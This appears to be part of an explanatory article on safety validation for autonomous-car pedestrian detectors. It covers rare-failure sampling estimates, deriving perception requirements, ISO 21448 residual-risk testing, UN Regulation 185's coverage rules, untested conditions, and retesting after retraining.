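| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Half of all frames missed | 77 of 100 | $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Half of all frames missed, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Learned $q$ | 52 of 100 | $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |

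A large number of failures and a small standard error don't guarantee a good estimate. Making the detector miss half of all frames caused the most crashes but gave a much worse estimate than the learned $q$, because almost all of those crashes involved long series of misses that the real detector would practically never produce. The estimate was more than thirty orders of magnitude below the one from the learned $q$, even though its standard error was only about a fifth of its value. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose about 18,000-fold.

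The estimate from the learned $q$ is more plausible, but nobody can check it by ordinary simulation, and it depends on the error model. That model leaves out false detections. Its inputs describe the object's type, position, rotation and visibility, but not the weather or time of day, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. It also treats misses in successive frames as independent given those inputs.

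Whether misses are independent from frame to frame matters most here. Suppose a detector misses 1% of all frames because glare makes it miss every frame on one drive in a hundred. The probability of 20 misses in a row is then 1%, whereas it would be $10^{-40}$ if the misses were independent and the average miss rate were the same. An error model that leaves out glare could therefore make a dangerous detector look almost perfect. A coverage search could help by identifying conditions, such as low sun, that the model needs to include.

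*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), describes a related method that handles several kinds of failure at once. The method trains a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to produce series of disturbances that are both likely and dangerous. In one test, the disturbances were errors in the observed position and speed of another car at a junction, over 24 time steps. The method represented the range of failures better than earlier ones did on the problems tested, which included an aircraft autopilot. Ordinary random sampling, run for comparison, took 4.2 days and six million runs for the junction and 520 days for a simulated moon landing. The junction result depends on how likely the tester assumes each observation error to be, and a detector's real errors could follow a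 different pattern.

Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to a requirement for the detector. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) searches for the levels of perception performance that keep the system's failure probability below a limit. In its simplest example, a camera-guided controller balances a pendulum, and the search varies the size of the errors in the pendulum's measured angle and speed. A full grid took 4.4 million simulations, while a Gaussian process found most of the acceptable error levels with 5,000. For a car, the result might be a minimum detection probability at each distance. A coverage search could then look for conditions in which the detector falls below that minimum, which would tie the failure threshold to crash risk.

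### Where the search fits in a safety argument

Two international standards cover different hazards from a car's electronics. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when an intact detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. In ISO 21448's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition.

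*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in the standard. The manufacturer identifies hazards, sets a limit for the remaining risk, looks for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and changes the design if necessary. It then tests known dangerous scenarios, gathers evidence about unknown ones, and monitors the cars after release. A coverage search is most useful for finding triggering conditions and testing known scenarios in detail. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends methods such as exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing.

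The standard's example for automatic emergency braking shows how much evidence a rate requires. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If the limit is $A$ events per kilometre, the test distance without a single event is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of passing a system that is too dangerous. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the $3/n$ bound in kilometres. If human drivers cause one such collision every 5 million kilometres, the test takes 15 million. After one event, the tester can't simply keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because the extra attempts give a bad system more chances to pass by luck. A test that allows one event from the start takes almost 24 million kilometres.

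ISO 21448 also allows a manufacturer to split the rate into how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does:

$$\text{failures per km} = \text{triggering conditions per km} \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{triggering condition}).$$

A coverage search can therefore identify conditions whose risk the team then measures. Suppose it finds that the detector fails in low sun, and the team retrains the detector. Recorded drives show that the car meets a pedestrian crossing in low sun at most 1.2 times per 1,000 kilometres. The team then runs 300 random simulations of such crossings and sees no dangerous miss, so the chance of a dangerous miss per crossing is at most 1.2%. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, the team can be at least 95% confident that the car averages no more than one dangerous miss of this kind in about 68,000 kilometres. Lowering that limit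 to one in 5 million kilometres would take about 22,000 simulations without a miss, or two and a half years at an hour per run.

That calculation would also assume an accurate simulator. Every other triggering condition adds failures to the total. Not every dangerous miss leads to a crash, so the limit for misses can be higher than the limit for crashes if the manufacturer can justify the difference. Betschinske and colleagues review many ways to reduce road testing, including scenario-based simulation, and conclude that none can fully replace it. They also found no published thresholds for how much scenario coverage is enough.

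### What regulators required by late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that manufacturers must show their systems are safe through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Failures or passes in a simulator like CARLA would therefore be weak evidence until the manufacturer had shown that the simulator was suitable for testing the detector.

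The rules were not yet binding in December 2026. They come in two versions, for countries with different approval systems. One is UN Regulation 185, under which authorities approve a vehicle before sale. According to the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, the regulation will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country must bring into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China was drafting mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports. In the United States, NHTSA was still collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance.

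Regulation 185 makes coverage part of the evidence. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (the ODD, or operational design domain, is the conditions in which the system is designed to drive). They must also use suitable techniques to explore the parameter space, and assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests.

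A coverage search could supply part of that evidence, but the regulation's coverage is much broader than the volume within $\delta$ of a set of tests. It includes normal driving, critical situations, system faults and the driving skills the car has demonstrated, so covering three conditions for one detector would be a small part of it. The rules also don't require a single percentage. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the UN meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In October 2026 the UN working group was planning further work on testing and the credibility of simulations, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs.

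Some rules already applied to other kinds of system. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The UN regulation for driver-assistance systems, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, has an annex on assessing the credibility of simulation tools.

### Conditions the tester never varied

A search explores only the conditions that the tester made into parameters. If the simulated pedestrian always wears a light coat, a search over sun height and distance could cover its whole failure region and never reveal that the detector misses people in dark coats at dusk. Neither $\delta$ nor the surrogate's uncertainty would show this gap, because the coat's colour isn't a parameter.

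A condition can also change without the tester noticing. In the stunt study, the controller succeeded in 4.9% of trials in fog and 20.1% in clear weather. But in the fog trials the car was rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the test began, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the fog or the rolling start caused the difference. A repair based on the fog result alone might have addressed the wrong problem.

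As a check, the tester can rerun 20 scenes that the detector passed, randomly changing everything the search held fixed, such as clothing, street, traffic and camera dirt. If several fail, the tester can change those conditions one at a time to find the cause and add it to the search parameters. If none fail, the upper limit on the rate of such failures is about 14%, as with 20 clean track tests, and it applies only to changes the simulator can make. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every influence in the real world, so road tests and monitoring after release are still necessary to find conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

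### After the detector is retrained

Once a team retrains the detector, the earlier test results apply only to the old version. Betschinske and colleagues point out that even small changes to software can shift its behaviour considerably. A team that ran 300 random tests on the old version without a failure can't count them towards a bound for the new one.

The stored tests are still useful for checking a new detector. If the car follows a scripted drive, the team can save the images and run the new detector on them without repeating the simulation, so it can recheck hundreds of old failures and passes quickly. The passes need rechecking too, because training on more low-sun images might make the detector worse at night. If the detector's output controls the car, the team has to run the full simulation again. A new camera or mounting position also requires new images.

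If the team trained the detector on the same images it had failed on, its success on those images is weak evidence of a repair. It may have learned to recognise one pedestrian on one street instead of learning to detect pedestrians in low sun. A fairer test uses new scenes from the same range of sun heights and distances, with different people and streets.

The retrained detector may also fail in places where the old one worked, so the team needs a new search. The old failures are sensible starting points, but the team should rescore them with the new detector before fitting the surrogate. Otherwise the old detector's passes will count as evidence about the new one, and the search may avoid the conditions where retraining made detection worse.
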